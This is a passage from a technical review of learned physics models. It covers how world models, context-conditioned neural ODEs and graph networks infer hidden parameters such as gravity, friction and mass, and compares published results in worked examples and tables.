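Röder and colleagues removed the need for the true value. Their system, DALI, adds an encoder to Dreamer that reads the last K observations and actions and outputs a context vector c_t. A small separate network then predicts the next observation from the current one, the action and c_t, and training minimises

‖o_{t+1} − f(o_t, a_t, c_t)‖²

The vector lowers this error only if it contains information missing from the current observation and action, such as gravity. Some versions add a loss that makes c_t and Dreamer's z_t linearly predictable from each other. Röder and colleagues leave h_t out of this loss because h_t holds details of the particular trajectory, which would not carry over to new physics.

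They prove that a short window is enough under three assumptions. Moments far apart in an episode must be nearly independent, the dynamics must change smoothly with the parameter, and the agent's actions must reveal differences in the physics. Using typical values for simulated control tasks, they estimate a window of about 64 steps in a 1,000-step episode. The assumption about actions is the identifiability condition again, so the theorem doesn't help when the motion reveals nothing about the physics.

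In Ball-in-Cup, an agent swings a ball on a string into a cup. Training covered gravity from 4.9 to 14.7 m/s² and string lengths from 0.15 to 0.45. Extrapolation tests went as low as 0.98 and as high as 19.6 m/s² for gravity, and as short as 0.03 and as long as 0.6 for the string. Inside the training range, all methods scored between 0.92 and 0.95. Outside it, DALI scored 0.372 from sensor readings and 0.273 from images. Ordinary Dreamer trained on the same varied physics scored only about 0.20 and 0.14, so DALI's scores were 88% and 96% higher. A randomly chosen DALI run beat a randomly chosen run of ordinary Dreamer somewhat more than 60% of the time. DALI failed less often than Dreamer at extreme gravity, but it still failed most of the time.

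Models that received the true values did worse than DALI on this test, scoring 0.227 and 0.278 from sensor readings. Röder and colleagues suggest that networks given true values overfit to the values in training. The pattern was weaker on Walker, which used the same gravity range and motor strengths of 0.5 to 1.5 in training and 0.1 to 2.0 in tests. Outside the training range, DALI scored 0.781 from sensor readings, compared with 0.702 and 0.749 for the models with true values and about 0.75 for ordinary Dreamer. From images, one of the models with true values scored highest, at 0.777 to DALI's 0.758. When one parameter was inside the training range and the other outside, the models with true values led in three of the four comparisons.

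The best DALI versions passed c_t only to the encoder, so during a rollout the recurrent state has to carry the information. Prasanna and colleagues found this arrangement weaker for pole length, but Röder and colleagues think the indirect route may filter out noisy estimates of c_t. The two sets of results don't settle how best to connect c_t to the model, and the answer may depend on how accurate c_t is.

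DALI also tests how the vector c_t affects the model's forecasts. In Ball-in-Cup, it shifts each of the vector's 8 numbers by one standard deviation, one at a time, and has the model roll out 50 steps with and without the shift. For each number, a classifier learns to distinguish 2,500 shifted rollouts from 2,500 unshifted ones. With no actions applied, increasing the number whose shifts were easiest to detect made the imagined ball swing faster and higher, as if the string were shorter and gravity stronger.

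It makes sense that one number moved both, because the timing of a small swing depends only on the ratio of gravity to length. When the string is taut, the ball's distance from the cup also reveals the string length, and a better encoder could have used that. The test shows that the forecasts depend on the vector and move in a sensible direction, but not that they move by the right amount, because Röder and colleagues did not compare the altered rollouts with a simulator run at the corresponding gravity.

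### Estimating named parameters

A model can also output the parameter itself if its true value is known during training. *PrivilegedDreamer* (Byrd, Crandell and colleagues, 2025) adds a second recurrent network to DreamerV2. This network estimates a parameter, such as a ball's mass, from the sequence of states and actions, and passes the estimate to the encoder. The world model also predicts the mass from h_t and z_t, and passes that prediction to the actor and critic. Training penalises both estimates for differing from the true mass, which the model does not receive once deployed.

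They trained agents on five simulated tasks for 2 million steps, with three random seeds each, and tested them on the same ranges:

| Task | Hidden parameter and range | Dreamer | With explicit estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running (Walker) | Contact friction, 0.05–4.5 | 716 | 766 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | Mass factor, 0.1–2.0 | 289 | 563 |
| Throwing a ball at a goal | Mass factor, 0.2–1.0 | 706 | 789 |
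| Sorting objects by weight | Mass factor, 0.2–1.0 | 168 | 555 |
| Moving a point to a target | Motor strength, 1–2 in each direction | 488 | 670 |

The new model's average reward was 41% higher than Dreamer's. The largest gain came in sorting, where heavy objects go left and light ones go right, so finding the target requires estimating the mass. The pendulum scores varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 147 for the new model and 214 for Dreamer. On the throwing task, an algorithm without a world model scored 946, beating both. Byrd and colleagues suspect that the agent had too few steps to estimate the mass and that errors accumulated in the long forecast of the ball's flight.

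In the ablations, adding a loss that trains h_t and z_t to encode the hidden parameter was not enough to make Dreamer's memory track both the state and the physics well. With this loss but no separate estimator, the average reward was 442, slightly below ordinary Dreamer's 473. Passing the resulting estimates to the actor and critic only brought it back to 473. Without the separate estimator, the estimates took more than 500 steps to converge in one task and settled on wrong values in others. With it, they came within 5% of the true value after a few steps.

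As with privileged parameters, someone has to identify and measure the relevant quantities, though here only for training. The agents received states, not images, and Byrd and colleagues did not test values outside the training ranges. An estimator trained on mass factors from 0.2 to 1.0 was never trained to recognize a factor of 2.

### Calibrating from a separate clip

Luo and colleagues compute their context vector from a short clip of a different episode with the same physics, rather than from true parameter values or the current episode. A small image network reduces each frame to 64 tracked points. The encoder joins these to the action taken at that moment, and a transformer (a network that weighs all parts of a sequence against one another) compresses the whole clip into one token, the context vector.

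The training data consist of groups of episodes, each recorded under one setting of the physics. For every training example, the program picks a group, takes a short segment to predict from one episode, and takes the calibration clip from another. With z_t as the encoded image and c as the vector computed from the clip, the loss for one step is

‖f(z_t, a_t, c) − z_{t+1}‖²

The starting positions and actions in the clip differ from those in the segment, so remembering them doesn't reduce the error. The two recordings reliably share only the physics, so the encoder can reduce the error only by extracting it. This separates θ from the state without anyone labelling θ or deciding which parameters matter. The separation is harder for DALI's context vector, because its window comes from the same episode it helps predict, so details of the trajectory can also lower its error.

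The four simulated tasks each had 135 physics settings for training and 15 for testing. In Push-T, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block with a hidden centre of mass. In BeerPong, a robot bounces a ball off a table and into a cup, and the table absorbs an unknown amount of energy. The other two are the two-link arm and the puck task, FetchSlide, described earlier. The percentages below are out of 75 planning tasks, so each planning task accounts for 1.3 percentage points.

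| Model | Push-T | Two-link arm | BeerPong | FetchSlide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, no calibration | 53.3 | 52.0 | 44.0 | 26.7 |
| With a 15-frame memory | 54.7 | 56.0 | 50.7 | 24.0 |
| With the whole clip as extra input | 58.7 | 61.3 | 82.7 | 54.7 |
| With the clip compressed to one vector | 62.7 | 61.3 | 80.0 | 56.0 |
| With parameters estimated from the clip | 57.3 | 69.3 | 77.3 | 69.3 |
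| With privileged parameters | 60.0 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 66.7 |

Compressing the clip into a vector raised success on every task. The gains on BeerPong and FetchSlide are far too large to be chance, but those on Push-T and the arm are seven tasks each and could be chance. The forecasts improved more consistently. In rollouts, the overlap between predicted and true outlines rose from 51.5 to 65.1 on Push-T, from 32.6 to 51.0 on the arm, from 27.7 to 46.3 on BeerPong and from 58.6 to 73.8 on FetchSlide. Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with LeWM, a latent world model that learns its own image encoder, and success again rose on all four tasks, though only from 17.3% to 28.0% on FetchSlide.

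The model with estimated parameters uses the same kind of encoder, but the encoder is trained to output the true mass, friction and other physical parameters. It passes these estimates to the same predictor that the privileged model uses. On the arm, the privileged model solved 65 tasks and the estimated one solved 52. Since the predictor is the same, the difference comes from errors in the estimated damping. Either a few seconds of random torques did not reveal the damping precisely, or the encoder failed to extract it. On FetchSlide, the estimated model solved two more tasks than the privileged one, which can only be due to luck or to errors that happened to help.

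The estimated model also solved 52 FetchSlide tasks, compared with 42 for the learned-vector model, although its forecasts overlapped less with the truth (69.6 to 73.8). The two measures can disagree because planning depends on where the puck stops, whereas the overlap counts every frame. Labels may therefore help planning when several parameters act together. On Push-T, the learned vector scored higher on overlap than even the privileged parameters (65.1 to 60.9). The privileged model has all the information about the centre of mass, so the learned vector must have been in a form that the predictor could use more easily.

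The version that receives the whole clip planned about as well as the compressed one but much more slowly, because its predictor has to reprocess all the extra frames at every step. One round of planning on Push-T took 323 seconds, compared with 33 for both the compressed version and plain DINO-WM. On three tasks, Luo and colleagues trained the whole-clip version for fewer passes over the data to keep the computing time comparable, so it might have done better with more training.

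A model's own memory is a good source of information about the physics while real observations keep arriving. DINO-WM is not recurrent, but its predictor reads a window of recent frames, which plays the role of Dreamer's h_t. When the model predicted one frame ahead from real frames, lengthening this window to 15 frames raised the overlap on the arm from 65.3 to 77.9, while the calibration clip raised it to 71.3. In rollouts from the first frame, the clip did better, reaching 51.0 compared with 41.5 for the longer window. When the planner could replan twice, the model with the longer window solved 96.0% of the arm tasks, compared with 93.3% for the model with the clip. A separate clip has the advantage of providing evidence before the first prediction, which matters most when there is only one strike or one throw.

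### Outside the range, and other limits

Only the damping sweep mentioned earlier went outside the training ranges. Luo and colleagues varied the damping of the arm's first joint beyond its training range of 0.005 to 0.020 N·m·s/rad, kept the second joint's damping fixed, and measured how closely the predicted images matched the real ones over 75 rollouts at each point. The privileged model was more accurate inside the range, but its accuracy fell sharply on both sides of it, while the model with the learned vector stayed accurate. In one example, the privileged model followed the arm for six steps, then its images blurred, and from the eleventh step they were an almost uniform blue with no arm in them.

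Luo and colleagues suggest that their model learned patterns of motion, whereas the privileged one overfitted to particular numbers. Another possible explanation is that the privileged predictor had never received a damping value of 0.03, and networks can behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs. The context encoder instead receives observations of a sluggish arm, and may output a vector close to the one for the most heavily damped arm in training. The predictor would then have a familiar input that represents the damping slightly wrongly. This would give a better image score, since an arm drawn slightly out of place is much closer to the truth than a blank frame. The sweep is good evidence that the learned vector fails less severely, but weaker evidence that the model has learned how damping works beyond 0.020.

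It also changed only one parameter in one task. In the Dreamer studies, models that received true values sometimes did worse outside the range than models without them, and sometimes better, so the same gap may not appear for friction or mass.

Luo and colleagues compared the vectors for clips of the T-block with its centre of mass at 8 new positions, using 10 clips for each. Neighbouring positions gave similar vectors, and distant ones gave vectors that pointed in opposite directions. Training had therefore organised the vectors by centre of mass without labels.

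The method's main practical drawback is that someone has to record several episodes under each setting of the physics and keep track of which belong together. That is simple with robots in a laboratory or simulator, but much harder with videos collected from elsewhere. If the groups also differed in lighting or camera angle, the vector could encode those too, since they would be just as constant within a group as the friction. The clip must also contain motion that reveals the parameter, so every BeerPong clip starts at the beginning of a throw to include the bounce. None of the comparisons included a physics engine fitted to the same clip, so they do not show how much accuracy the method loses by not using equations.

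Finally, the physics must stay constant, because the model computes the vector once and uses it for the whole rollout. If a puck slides from wood onto felt, the model will keep predicting with the wood's friction. DALI recomputes its vector from recent steps and could in principle follow such a change, but Röder and colleagues also kept the parameters fixed within each episode.

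## Neural ODEs shared across environments

The latent models above predict in fixed steps, from one frame to the next. A neural ODE, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, works in continuous time. (An ODE, or ordinary differential equation, describes how fast a state changes.) A network f receives the current state s and outputs its rate of change, ds/dt = f(s). A numerical solver then adds up these rates to reach a later time:

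s(t₁) = s(t₀) + ∫ f(s(t)) dt, integrated from t₀ to t₁

A standard solver, fourth-order Runge–Kutta, evaluates the network four times in each short step and takes a weighted average of the results. Training compares the forecast with the recorded states and passes the gradient of the error back through the solver to the network's weights. Because the network learns a rate of change, the recorded states can be unevenly spaced in time, and a model trained at one time interval can forecast at another. But f receives only the state, so the network still has no input for a hidden parameter.

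### One pendulum on two planets

A frictionless pendulum on a 1 m rod has two state variables, its angle q and its angular velocity ω. They change according to

dq/dt = ω, dω/dt = −g sin q

For small swings, the pendulum's frequency is √g/2π, which is 0.50 Hz on Earth and 0.31 Hz on Mars. Suppose one neural ODE trains on equal numbers of recordings from both planets. At the same angle q, the acceleration is −9.8 sin q in the Earth recordings and −3.7 sin q in the Mars recordings. As with the two pucks, a network fitted to these accelerations learns their mean, −6.75 sin q, so its predicted pendulum swings at 0.41 Hz. After six seconds, the predicted pendulum is half a cycle behind the real one on Earth, at the opposite end of the arc. Training on whole trajectories could produce a different frequency, but no single frequency fits both planets.

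Nzoyem, Barton and Deakin (2024) ran a larger version of this experiment in *Neural Context Flows for Meta-Learning of Dynamical Systems*. They trained on 25 environments (an environment is one setting of the physical parameters) with gravities from 2 to 24 m/s² and four recorded trajectories each. They then tested on two new gravities inside that range, 10.25 and 14.75 m/s², using one trajectory from each for calibration.

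| Approach | Mean squared error, training gravities | Mean squared error, new gravities |
|---|---|---|
| One network for all gravities | 0.949 | 115 |
| A separate network for each gravity | 0.018 | 0.459 |
| One network with a context vector for each gravity | 0.010 | 0.000036 |

The single network's forecasts must have diverged, because the pendulum's angle and speed stay within narrow limits and a wrong frequency alone could not produce an error of 115. The separate networks overfitted their few trajectories, and each new one took 5.7 minutes to train, while fitting a new context vector took half a minute. But with up to 12 trajectories per gravity, the separate networks became the most accurate on the training gravities. Sharing a network therefore helps most when there is little data per environment.

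### CoDA: a small shift in the weights

Kirchmeyer, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to New Physical Systems via Context-Informed Dynamics Model*, proposed a method called CoDA, in which the context vector changes the network's weights. The weights for environment e are

w_e = w₀ + B c_e

Here the weights w₀ and the matrix B are shared by all environments, and c_e is the environment's context vector, which has only one or two numbers. B has one column for each number in c_e, and each column is a direction in which all the weights can move together.

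Training adjusts w₀, B and every c_e together to reduce forecast error, with a penalty that keeps B and the contexts small. For a new environment, the program freezes w₀ and B and sets c to zero. It forecasts the calibration trajectory, calculates how the error changes with c, adjusts c, and repeats until the forecast fits. It can then forecast from other starting states with the same c.

For the pendulum, suppose w₀ gives an acceleration of −6 sin q and each unit of c adds −sin q. Earth then has c = 3.8 and Mars has c = −2.3. Given a recording under a gravity of 5 m/s², the optimiser would find c = −1. Fitting c closely resembles system identification, except that the function containing c was learned from data.

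A context with so few numbers can be enough because many physical laws are linear in their parameters; for example, −g sin q is linear in g. Kirchmeyer and colleagues prove that in such cases the training gradients from all environments lie in a space with no more dimensions than there are varying parameters. In their experiments, the error was lowest when the context had as many numbers as varying parameters. Shorter contexts lost information, and longer ones did slightly worse.

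The experiments covered four simulated systems, two of them governed by partial differential equations, so their state varies over space as well as time. Each system had four new environments, with one calibration trajectory of 10 or 20 time steps for each environment.

| System | Varying parameters | Training environments | New parameter values | Error, training environments | Error, new environments |
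|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey (Lotka–Volterra) | 2 | 9 | Mostly outside the training range | 1.35 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Yeast metabolism | 2 | 9 | Inside | 2.20 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.86 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Reacting chemicals (Gray–Scott) | 2 | 4 | Inside | 9.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Fluid flow (Navier–Stokes) | 1 | 5 | Inside | 8.35 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.65 × 10⁻⁴ |

CoDA was about as accurate in new environments as in the training ones. But MAML, which updates all the weights from a shared starting point, had an error of 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ in the predator–prey training environments and 0.032 in the new ones. Calibrating CoDA on ten trajectories instead of one reduced its predator–prey error only from 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.20 × 10⁻⁵, as expected with only two numbers to fit.

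Only the predator–prey test used parameters outside the training range, and these were only slightly outside it. Both parameters ranged from 0.5 to 1.0 in training, and in three of the four new environments at least one was 1.125. Kirchmeyer and colleagues then varied both parameters from 0.25 to 1.25, giving 2,601 environments. Errors were very low inside the training range, stayed low just outside it, and rose further away.

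### Neural Context Flows: learning how the dynamics change

Neural Context Flows leave the weights alone and give the context to the network as an input, so that ds/dt = f(s, c). With only a few training environments, such a network could fit each training context correctly and behave erratically between them. Nzoyem and colleagues discourage this by predicting each environment from the contexts of others, using a Taylor expansion:

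f(s, c_e) ≈ f(s, c_j) + ∇_c f(s, c_j) · (c_e − c_j)

The gradient ∇_c f describes how the rate of change responds to a small change in the context. In the pendulum example, the program can use it to predict the swing on Earth from the context for Mars. The Martian acceleration is −3.7 sin q, the gradient is −sin q, and the contexts differ by 6.1, so the predicted acceleration on Earth is −3.7 sin q − 6.1 sin q = −9.8 sin q. This is exact because gravity enters the equation linearly. For parameters that enter nonlinearly, a second-order version adds a term for curvature.

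During training, the program picks a few environments j, makes one forecast from each, and compares each forecast with the recording from environment e. The forecasts can all be right only if the network has learned how the dynamics vary with the context. The method also pulls the contexts closer together, because a Taylor expansion is accurate only over short distances. For a new environment, the program switches the expansion off, freezes the network and fits c to one trajectory by gradient descent, as CoDA does. The contexts are much longer than CoDA's, with 1,024 numbers for the predator–prey system.

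The table compares the second-order version with CoDA, which Nzoyem and colleagues retrained. The Sel'kov model describes a chemical reaction that oscillates at some parameter values and reaches a steady state at others. The Brusselator models another oscillating reaction.

| System (scale of errors) | CoDA, training environments | CoDA, new environments | Neural Context Flows, training environments | Neural Context Flows, new environments |
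|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey (× 10⁻⁵) | 1.40 | 2.19 | 1.68 | 1.99 |
| Yeast metabolism (× 10⁻⁴) | 5.06 | 4.22 | 3.33 | 2.83 |
| Sel'kov model (× 10⁻³) | 156 | 8.28 | 6.42 | 2.03 |
| Brusselator (× 10⁻¹) | 25.4 | 19.5 | 3.46 | 3.77 |
| Gray–Scott (× 10⁻³) | 1.23 | 0.75 | 6.15 | 3.40 |
| Fluid flow (× 10⁻³) | 7.69 | 7.08 | 2.92 | 2.79 |

Neural Context Flows had lower error than CoDA in new environments on five of the six systems, most clearly on the Sel'kov model and the Brusselator. The first-order version failed on the Sel'kov model, with an error of 0.677, so the curvature term matters there. On the predator–prey and yeast systems, the gap between the two methods was smaller than the spread across CoDA's training runs. On fluid flow, CoDA's error was about seven times what Kirchmeyer and colleagues had reported, and their figure would have beaten Neural Context Flows. The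 teams generated their own data and used different networks, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the ranking may depend on tuning.

Four of the six tests by Nzoyem and colleagues reuse CoDA's design, and in three of those four the new parameter values lie inside the training range, although the paper describes all six as extrapolation. Their best evidence outside the training range is a sweep of 625 predator–prey environments, where the forecasts were off by less than 2% almost everywhere and by about 15% in one corner of the sweep.

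The method can also produce several forecasts for one scene by expanding around different contexts, and the spread between them is used to estimate uncertainty. This spread is often too small. A band of three standard deviations either side of the mean should contain nearly all the true values, but it contained 56% of them in the predator–prey training environments and 11% for fluid flow.

### Function encoders: coefficients by least squares

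Both methods above need gradient descent for each new environment, which may be too slow for a robot whose load has just changed. Ingebrand, Thorpe and Topcu (2024), in *Zero-Shot Transfer of Neural ODEs*, replace it with a short calculation. They train k networks, called basis functions, and represent every environment as a weighted sum of them:

ds/dt = c₁f₁(s) + c₂f₂(s) + … + c_k f_k(s)

The coefficients c₁ to c_k serve as the context vector. To find them for a new environment, the program takes pairs of consecutive states from the calibration data and integrates each basis function from the first state of each pair to get a predicted change. It then uses least squares to find the coefficients that make the weighted sum of these predicted changes best match the observed changes. Engineers use the same regression to estimate the physical parameters of robot arms, but here the basis functions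 are learned in training.

For the pendulum, a single basis function with acceleration −sin q would be enough. At an angle of 30°, it predicts a change in angular velocity of −0.05 rad/s over 0.1 s. If the recording shows −0.49 rad/s, the coefficient is 9.8.

Ingebrand and colleagues used 100 basis functions for robots and calculated the coefficients in milliseconds. Their forecasts were most accurate when they first trained a model of the average dynamics and used the basis functions only to model deviations from that average. Each training update used data from 50 systems, compared with the four to nine environments in CoDA's experiments.

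The experiments used two simulated MuJoCo robots, the two-legged Half-Cheetah and the four-legged Ant, with hidden limb lengths, friction and motor strength. Calibration used 200 data points, about seven seconds of motion. On both robots, the function encoder gave better long forecasts than a plain neural ODE. It also beat a neural ODE given the true hidden parameters. That model was accurate one step ahead but unstable over long forecasts. The test data were collected in the same way as the training data, so these results show interpolation.

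For a simulated quadrotor of unknown mass, with 2,000 calibration points, the model's forecasts stayed accurate across the range of masses, though slightly less so for light ones. The plain neural ODE's forecasts got worse quickly as the mass moved away from the average. The controller could steer the quadrotor to a hover with either model because it kept replanning, but with the plain one it had to correct the height constantly.

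The one test outside the training range used the Van der Pol oscillator, whose parameter μ ran from 0.1 to 3.0 in training. At μ = 4.0, the forecast still followed the true motion reasonably well. This case is favourable because μ only multiplies a fixed term in the equation, so a weighted sum of basis functions can represent any value of μ. A hidden limb length enters a robot's equations in a more complicated way. The basis functions are also unreliable in states that training did not cover, and a larger parameter can push a system into those states.

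### Turning a context into a physical parameter

None of these methods requires the true value of gravity to forecast, but estimating gravity from the context requires labels.

In the pendulum example, Earth had c = 3.8 and Mars had c = −2.3. Suppose a second training run produced a matrix B half as large. Its contexts would then be 7.6 and −4.6, and every acceleration would be the same as before. The run could also have chosen shared weights that give −5 sin q instead of −6 sin q, which would shift all the contexts. In general, for any invertible matrix A and any offset b,

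w₀ + Bc = (w₀ − BA⁻¹b) + (BA⁻¹)(Ac + b)

The contexts c and Ac + b can give the same weights and therefore the same forecasts, so trajectories cannot distinguish them. The penalty on large contexts may favour one scale over another, but that scale has no connection to physical units such as metres per second squared. Where a network receives the context as an input, the context could even be transformed nonlinearly, because another network could undo the change.

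Kirchmeyer and colleagues plotted their learned predator–prey contexts against the true parameters and found a linear relationship. They worked out the conversion from contexts to parameters using the true values for all the training environments (nine for predator–prey, four for Gray–Scott and five for fluid flow), then used it to estimate the parameters of new environments. The estimates were off by 0.10% to 0.37% on average inside the training region and by 0.51% to 0.74% outside it. Their theorem also requires known parameters for a set of environments that covers every kind of variation. When the dynamics are nonlinear in the state, the guarantee holds only for small contexts, which is their explanation for why estimates worsen far from the training values.

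If the conversion to physical parameters is exactly linear with an offset, fitting it takes few labels. Two environments with different known gravities fix the scale and offset for one parameter, and three suitably chosen environments are enough for two parameters. But labels can't recover parameters that the motion doesn't determine, such as the separate values of g and l for a freely swinging pendulum.

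The linear relationship is not guaranteed either. Nzoyem and colleagues prove that it holds for their first-order method if the true dynamics are linear in the parameters and training reaches zero error. When they repeated the predator–prey test with their own version of CoDA, the recovered parameters had a mean squared error of 0.0157, or a typical error of about 0.13 on values between 0.6 and 1.1. This was much worse than the original result.

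### Adapting without gradient steps

Kirchmeyer and colleagues fitted each context by gradient descent because earlier work had found that encoders, which calculate the context directly from the data, tended to underfit. Later models calculate it directly again, using far more training data. A transformer receives the calibration data along with the state to forecast from, and adapts "in context", meaning that its weights don't change. The clip encoder of Luo and colleagues also works this way.

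*ENMA* (Koupaï, Le Boudec and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to partial differential equations. The model compresses each frame of the simulation into a set of latent vectors. One transformer reads the history, and a second generates the next frame a few vectors at a time. The calibration data can be the opening frames of the trajectory being predicted or a separate trajectory with the same parameters and a different initial state. For each equation, the model was trained on 12,000 trajectories, ten for each of about 1,200 parameter settings.

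For the results in the table, the model received one separate trajectory and only the first frame of the trajectory it had to forecast. The errors are relative, so a forecast of zero everywhere would have an error of 1.

| Equation | Training range | Values outside the range | Error inside | Error outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advection (movement at constant speed) | Speed −5 to 5 | 5 to 7 in either direction | 0.202 | 0.807 |
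| Damped wave | Speed 100–500, damping 0–50 | Speed 500–550, damping 50–60 | 0.154 | 0.502 |
| Gray–Scott | F 0.023–0.045, k 0.059–0.064 | F 0.045–0.0467, k 0.057–0.059 | 0.048 | 0.134 |
| Fluid vorticity | Viscosity 10⁻³–10⁻² | 10⁻⁵–10⁻⁴ | 0.086 | 0.320 |

The errors outside the range are roughly three to four times those inside it, even for the wave equation, where the new speeds are at most 10% above the old maximum. The advection error of 0.807 is little better than forecasting zero. Zebra, an earlier in-context model, outperformed ENMA outside the range on three of these four equations but did far worse on advection.

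Ahmed and Yang (2026), in *In-Context Estimation and Prediction for Parametric ODEs*, help explain how a network with fixed weights can adapt. Fitting an ODE's parameters is generally a nonconvex problem, so gradient descent needs a good starting point. They construct a transformer whose layers first search coarsely over the possible parameters and then refine the best candidate by gradient descent. These gradient steps happen within the forward pass and update the parameter estimate, not the weights. They prove that such a transformer exists, but that doesn't guarantee training will find it. The theory also assumes that the equation's form is known, that the parameters are identifiable, and that new systems come from the same distribution as the training ones. They train their estimator on true parameter values, so its outputs have physical units and the coordinate ambiguity doesn't arise.

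Most other recent evidence also comes from new settings within the training ranges. *In-Context Learning for Multi-Fidelity Multiscale Model Closure and Cross-Operator Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) reports that a model adapts to unseen equations from five examples, but those equations' coefficients come from the same ranges as in training. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) tests a frozen model that works from images. Under unseen force strengths, the model's accuracy at picking the correct next image rose from 11.7% with no context to 32.9% with the longest context.

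In-context models have not clearly displaced the earlier methods. Koupaï and colleagues compared ENMA with other transformers and with networks that learn whole solutions, but not with CoDA or Neural Context Flows, so there is no direct comparison on the same data. The two approaches also suit different amounts of data. CoDA learned from as few as four environments with one trajectory each, whereas ENMA had hundreds of times as many environments for each equation. In-context models are attractive when simulations take little compute and many new systems need quick forecasts, because they adapt in one pass. When recordings are scarce, fitting a short context has the advantage that the program can keep adjusting it until the forecast matches the calibration data. If the match is still poor at the end, the new system may lie outside the learned family of dynamics.

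## Graph networks that carry or infer material properties

CoDA and Neural Context Flows describe a whole scene with one context vector. This suits a pendulum, but on a table of pucks with different masses, a forecast depends on which puck is heavy. A graph network can store each property with the object it belongs to.

### A collision as a message

A graph network simulator treats objects, or small pieces of a larger object, as nodes, and puts an edge between two nodes that can affect each other. Each node has a list of features, such as position, velocity and possibly mass. Sanchez-Gonzalez, Heess and colleagues (2018), in *Graph Networks as Learnable Physics Engines for Inference and Control*, set out a general form of the algorithm. With n_i for the features of node i, e_ij for the features of the edge from i to j, and g for scene-wide quantities such as gravity, one round computes

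e′_ij = f_e(g, n_i, n_j, e_ij)  (a message along each edge)

ē_j = Σ_i e′_ij  (the sum of the messages arriving at node j)

n′_j = f_n(g, n_j, ē_j)  (the update of node j)

Here f_e and f_n are small neural networks. Every edge uses the same f_e and every node the same f_n, so the simulator can run on scenes with different numbers of objects. The final node features give the change in each object's state, and repeating this calculation produces a rollout. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues trained one network on simulated swimming chains with 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 or 9 links. Its forecasts were also accurate for chains of 7 and 10 links, but got gradually worse from 11 to 15.

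Suppose a 1 kg puck slides at 1 m/s on a frictionless table and hits a resting puck head-on, and the pair keeps all its kinetic energy. The struck puck leaves at 2m₁/(m₁ + m₂) times the incoming speed, which is 1 m/s if it weighs 1 kg and 0.67 m/s if it weighs 2 kg. In a graph network, the natural message is the impulse that passes between the pucks:

J = 2m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂) × 1 m/s

The impulse is 1 kg·m/s for the light puck and 1.33 kg·m/s for the heavy one, so the edge function f_e needs both masses. The node update divides the impulse by the puck's own mass, which gives 1.33/2 = 0.67 m/s for the heavy puck. Without the masses, a network trained on equal numbers of both collisions would predict 0.83 m/s every time.

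A graph network can take objects' masses as inputs or infer them from earlier motion. One collision between two pucks reveals only the ratio of their masses, because a 5 kg puck hitting a 10 kg puck produces the same speeds as a 1 kg puck hitting a 2 kg puck. The ratio is enough to predict the next collision between the same two pucks, but not how either would move when pushed with a known force.

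Ordinary training does not force the messages to be impulses. Wang, Numerow and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum-Conserving Graph Neural Networks for Deformable Objects*, found that existing graph networks handle new material parameters easily but track momentum poorly, because they predict each node's acceleration separately. Such a network could correctly predict 0.67 m/s for the 2 kg puck but have the other rebound at 0.2 m/s instead of 0.33, raising the total momentum from 1 to 1.13 kg·m/s. Their network instead predicts an impulse for each edge, which guarantees that momentum stays constant.

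### A stored graph of inferred properties

Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues represented a system as two graphs. A static graph holds fixed properties such as masses, link lengths and motor strengths, and a dynamic graph holds positions, velocities and the current motor commands. When the static graph is hidden, a recurrent graph network reads the dynamic graphs from a 20-step identification phase in which random commands move the system. It outputs a graph with learned vectors in place of the masses and lengths. The forward model receives this graph and the current state at each forecast step. The two networks are trained together to reduce forecast error, so they need no labels for mass or length.

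The program can store the inferred graph and reuse it from any starting position, whereas Dreamer's memory resets with each episode.

In 100-step rollouts on several simulated systems, including a pendulum, a cart with a pole, a running robot and a robot arm, the model with no identification phase had the largest errors and the model with the true parameters had the smallest. The model with inferred properties generally did well, and on some systems came very close to the one with true parameters. Supplying a graph inferred from a system with different parameters produced errors as large as with no identification, or larger, which shows that the forecasts depended on the inferred physics.

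Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues also tested the model on three pendulums with different hidden lengths. After a 20-step identification phase with motor commands, its forecasts followed each pendulum closely for the next 80 steps. When the identification phase had no commands, the forecasts were very poor. They call the lengths unidentifiable without commands, although the timing of a free swing does reveal a pendulum's length if gravity is known. The test doesn't show whether the 20 steps contained too little motion or the network failed because it had trained only on identification phases with random commands.

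### Inferring a distribution over masses

Arul Prakash and Tucker (2021), in *Graph network for learning bi-directional physics*, trained one graph network both to forecast particles' motion and to infer a probability distribution over their masses, which shows the model's uncertainty in a way a single estimate cannot. The inference part is a normalizing flow, which uses a series of invertible learned functions to transform random numbers from a bell curve into samples from the desired distribution. Another part predicts the ratios between particles' masses, which can be determined from collisions. Training requires the true masses of at least some particles.

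Arul Prakash and Tucker used 10 simulations of 1,000 steps for each kind of interaction, with 200 particles for collisions and 4 for springs and gravity. For collisions, the particle masses clustered around two values, and the inferred distribution had peaks at both. For springs, the true mass distribution had several small peaks, which the inferred one smoothed out. They had expected some smoothing because they chose a training objective that penalises leaving out a possible mass more than including an impossible one.

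To check the distributions, they compared the average inferred mass with the true average and found no significant difference. This is weak evidence that the distributions match, since very different distributions can have the same average. Even identical distributions would not show that the model assigned each particle its correct mass, which is needed to forecast a collision.

The forecasting results were mixed. For collisions, the error in the predicted next velocity was 0.003 to 0.006, compared with 0.053 for the better of two earlier graph networks. With springs, the error ranged from 0.0007 to 0.093 depending on the simulation's frame rate, and for one form of gravity an earlier network was more accurate at every frame rate. These errors are all for predictions one step ahead, so they are weak evidence of accuracy over long rollouts. The method also allows only one unknown property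 per particle.

### Conditioning a simulator on known material values

If the material is known, the simplest approach is to add its properties to each node's features. Choi and Kumar (2024), in *Inverse analysis of granular flows using differentiable graph neural network simulator*, did this for collapsing blocks of granular material. They trained on 385 two-dimensional simulations at five friction angles from 15° to 45°. The tangent of the friction angle corresponds to the friction coefficient μ. Generating this data takes a lot of computation because the simulations use the material point method, a conventional solver that represents the material as many moving points.

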